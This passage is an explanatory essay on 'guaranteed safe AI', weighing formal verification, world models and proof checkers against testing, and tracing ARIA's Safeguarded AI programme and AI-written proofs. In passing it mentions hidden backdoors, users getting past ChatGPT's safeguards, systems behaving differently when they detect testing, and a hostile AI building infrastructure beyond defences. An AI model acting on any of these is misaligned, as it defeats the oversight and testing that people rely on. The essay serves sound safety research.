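Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, nevertheless propose extending formal guarantees to the effects of advanced AI systems on the outside world. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. They want each system to come with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

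- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. It should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate what could happen.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society decides through collective deliberation how much risk to allow.
- **A verifier** produces evidence that others can check, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of harm, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

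This is the same division as in model checking, but the model is much larger. For the office assistant, three bits would no longer be enough, because the world model would have to cover the people who receive the assistant's messages and what they might do with them.

The argument for attempting this is that testing can't provide enough confidence. Testers may miss a serious failure, and a developer could hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Test results also apply only to conditions like those in the tests, which is a particular problem if a system can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

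Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This estimate is generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of finishing its first million miles without a failure. It would take about three million failure-free miles to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Even then, the result might not hold if other drivers changed their behaviour around such cars.

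The paper's example of what theory can achieve is bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument against relying on trial and error alone. However, bridge designers have well-tested equations for the loads and materials they need to model, and nothing comparable exists for how people will respond to an AI system's advice.

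### Whether a world model can be checked

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, discussed this with a reader of an earlier version of the plan. Dalrymple had accepted that nobody could know enough about the world to prove that no unlucky coincidence would ever cause a catastrophe, and proposed instead to prove bounds on the probability of a catastrophe. The reader doubted that this was feasible even in principle. COOL-MC, for instance, runs a policy in every reachable state, and a world model would have far too many states for that. A program that stopped when its time ran out would miss some states, and if it merged states into groups, the result would depend on how good the grouping was.

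Dalrymple agreed that the program would have to group states, probably with learned groupings, and that tighter bounds would take more computation. The disagreement was about soundness. Dalrymple maintained that a program can compute guaranteed bounds in finite time even for a model with uncountably many states, such as one in which positions are real numbers. One way is to use interval Markov decision processes, which give a range for each transition probability. A poor grouping makes the bound looser but not wrong. If the bound is too loose to justify confidence in the AI system, nobody deploys the system, so the failure wastes effort but does not cause a disaster.

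This answers the objection in principle, because such bounds exist for small systems. But a bound for a large system could be sound and still too loose to be useful, as a bound of 100% on the probability of catastrophe would be. Dalrymple did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well, and thought AI systems would have to help search for proofs. Dalrymple thought the hard part was finding a way to build world models out of smaller parts, at several levels of detail. The reader found this persuasive.

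### Physics, biology and systems designed for proof

Andrew Dickson's online essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety focuses on the model gap. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove what an AI system will do in the world.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replied that the basic laws are known. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary experience, and each branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules. Another participant objected that this is of little use to a verifier. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and these depend on measurements. Someone who knew only quantum field theory would not know how water freezes under pressure. Dickson's side has the better argument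 here, because a verifier needs a model that is both accurate and small enough to compute with, and knowing the basic laws does not provide one.

Omohundro's stronger reply was that engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible, instead of having to verify whatever systems already exist. Turing's result about halting doesn't prevent anyone from writing a particular program together with a proof about it. For example, the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input, though according to Tolmach and Klaus this took years of expert work.

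Designing a system for proof makes it easier to verify what the system itself does, but helps much less with its effects on everything else. One participant in the discussion gave the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and triggers an unknown bug. To rule that out, a proof would have to cover the code of every system the program might contact. The participant expected this to be much harder still in biology.

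When asked whether the aim was to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said it was narrower: software without security holes, hardware that does not leak signals, and other infrastructure that can withstand attacks by AI systems. The questioner accepted that this could usefully supplement work on the AI systems themselves, but pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

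### "Formal Verification is Overrated"

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) criticises the claim that we could rely mainly on formal methods. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a related tool, the testing library Hypothesis, which has about a million users, and supports formal methods as one part of a portfolio.

Even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million. The best solution is to check what the system proposes instead of verifying its weights. Omohundro suggested letting an untrusted AI system propose an action or a design together with a proof that it meets a stated goal. A small trusted program then checks the proof, which takes little compute, and rejects the proposal if the check fails. The size of the network doesn't matter with this method, but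 someone still has to write the goal and a model of what the action would do.

That leads to the objection that guaranteed safe AI has only moved the problem "around a bit". Instead of showing that an AI system is safe, its developers have to show that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably respond that tests also rest on strong assumptions, such as that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. An explicit model at least lets other people see and challenge its assumptions. For a program like Raft, engineers can also compare the model with thousands of logs. No such logs exist for the long-term effects of an AI system on society, so the objection is much stronger there.

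Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. The talk compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. A weaker but realistic requirement would be for a machine to prove that it never makes a sequence from a list of known pathogens. This would be worth having, but it would not stop anyone from making a dangerous sequence not on the list.

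The talk also considers using AI only to write verified software, instead of building generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes such software but doubts that it could replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. A rule that AI may only be a tool would not last long either, because anyone could ask the tool for the best next action, carry it out and ask again. Omohundro's proposal partly avoids this problem because it lets a capable AI system act as long as each action comes with a proof. It works only if the system cannot act without passing the proof check.

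### What cheaper proofs have changed

Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a PhD by 2026. That forecast has been largely accurate, and these systems have made formal proofs much easier to produce.

Helwer (2026) writes in *The changing role of finite-state model checking* that TLA+ users could traditionally check a finite model for about 20% of the effort of a full proof and get perhaps 80% of the confidence. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) attributes the missing confidence to the small size of the models checked. The standard checker, TLC, lists states one by one, so engineers typically run it on something like three computers and values from 1 to 4. A proof covers any number of computers, but it requires an inductive invariant and many small steps, and almost nobody wrote one. AI agents can now write such proofs, and the best model proved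 31 (44.3%) of the 70 hardest problems in a new benchmark of real systems and protocols.

The largest project so far concerns ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). No person could read that much, but nobody needs to, because a small, trustworthy proof checker rejects every invalid proof, including any nonsense a language model invents (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025).

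No checker can do the same for the model and the specification. The Anthropic project kept both gaps narrow through its choice of problem. It worked with compiled code, so it didn't need an AI system's interpretation of what the source code does, and "the program does not crash" is easy to state. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled processor and operating system. All of them could hold for a library that returns wrong answers. Antithesis notes that the project covers only programs that do one thing at a time, which is why its own Raft proofs are about TLA+ models and not the code.

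In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) thinks that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but does not feel confident in a system just because someone has verified it. Keles writes that people used to ask how they can prove things and now ask what they can prove. Tolmach and Klaus similarly say the bottleneck is specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions.

The checking tools can have bugs too. Konnov (2026), in *Who checks the model checkers?*, reports that engineers were still finding serious bugs in TLC and in Apalache, a symbolic checker for the same language, in early 2026. Several new checkers, many of them written with AI, have appeared since. Konnov's project generates random specifications, runs them through different checkers and looks for differences in the results.

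### Where the programmes and developers stand

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop Dalrymple's approach, but the programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA said it had stopped selecting a team for TA2, the part meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI (ARIA, 2025). It widened another part into a toolkit for mathematical assurance, which would cover software, hardware and multi-agent systems as well as the control of physical systems.

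ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that the programme will apply these tools to cybersecurity. Dalrymple is now its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, is its director. The £59 million programme now aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. A project on certifying AI agents in the world is still active, while one on verifying neural networks has closed. ARIA gave the rapid advance of frontier AI as the reason for the change, so the change is weak evidence about whether the original plan would have worked. The new aim is close to the narrower one that Omohundro defended.

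As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have published a formal proof about the behaviour of a deployed language model. Anthropic's proofs are about software that Claude analysed, not about Claude's own behaviour. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for whole tasks carried out by language-model agents. The closest proofs in use are about an agent's permissions, which engineers can specify exactly and enforce with ordinary software.
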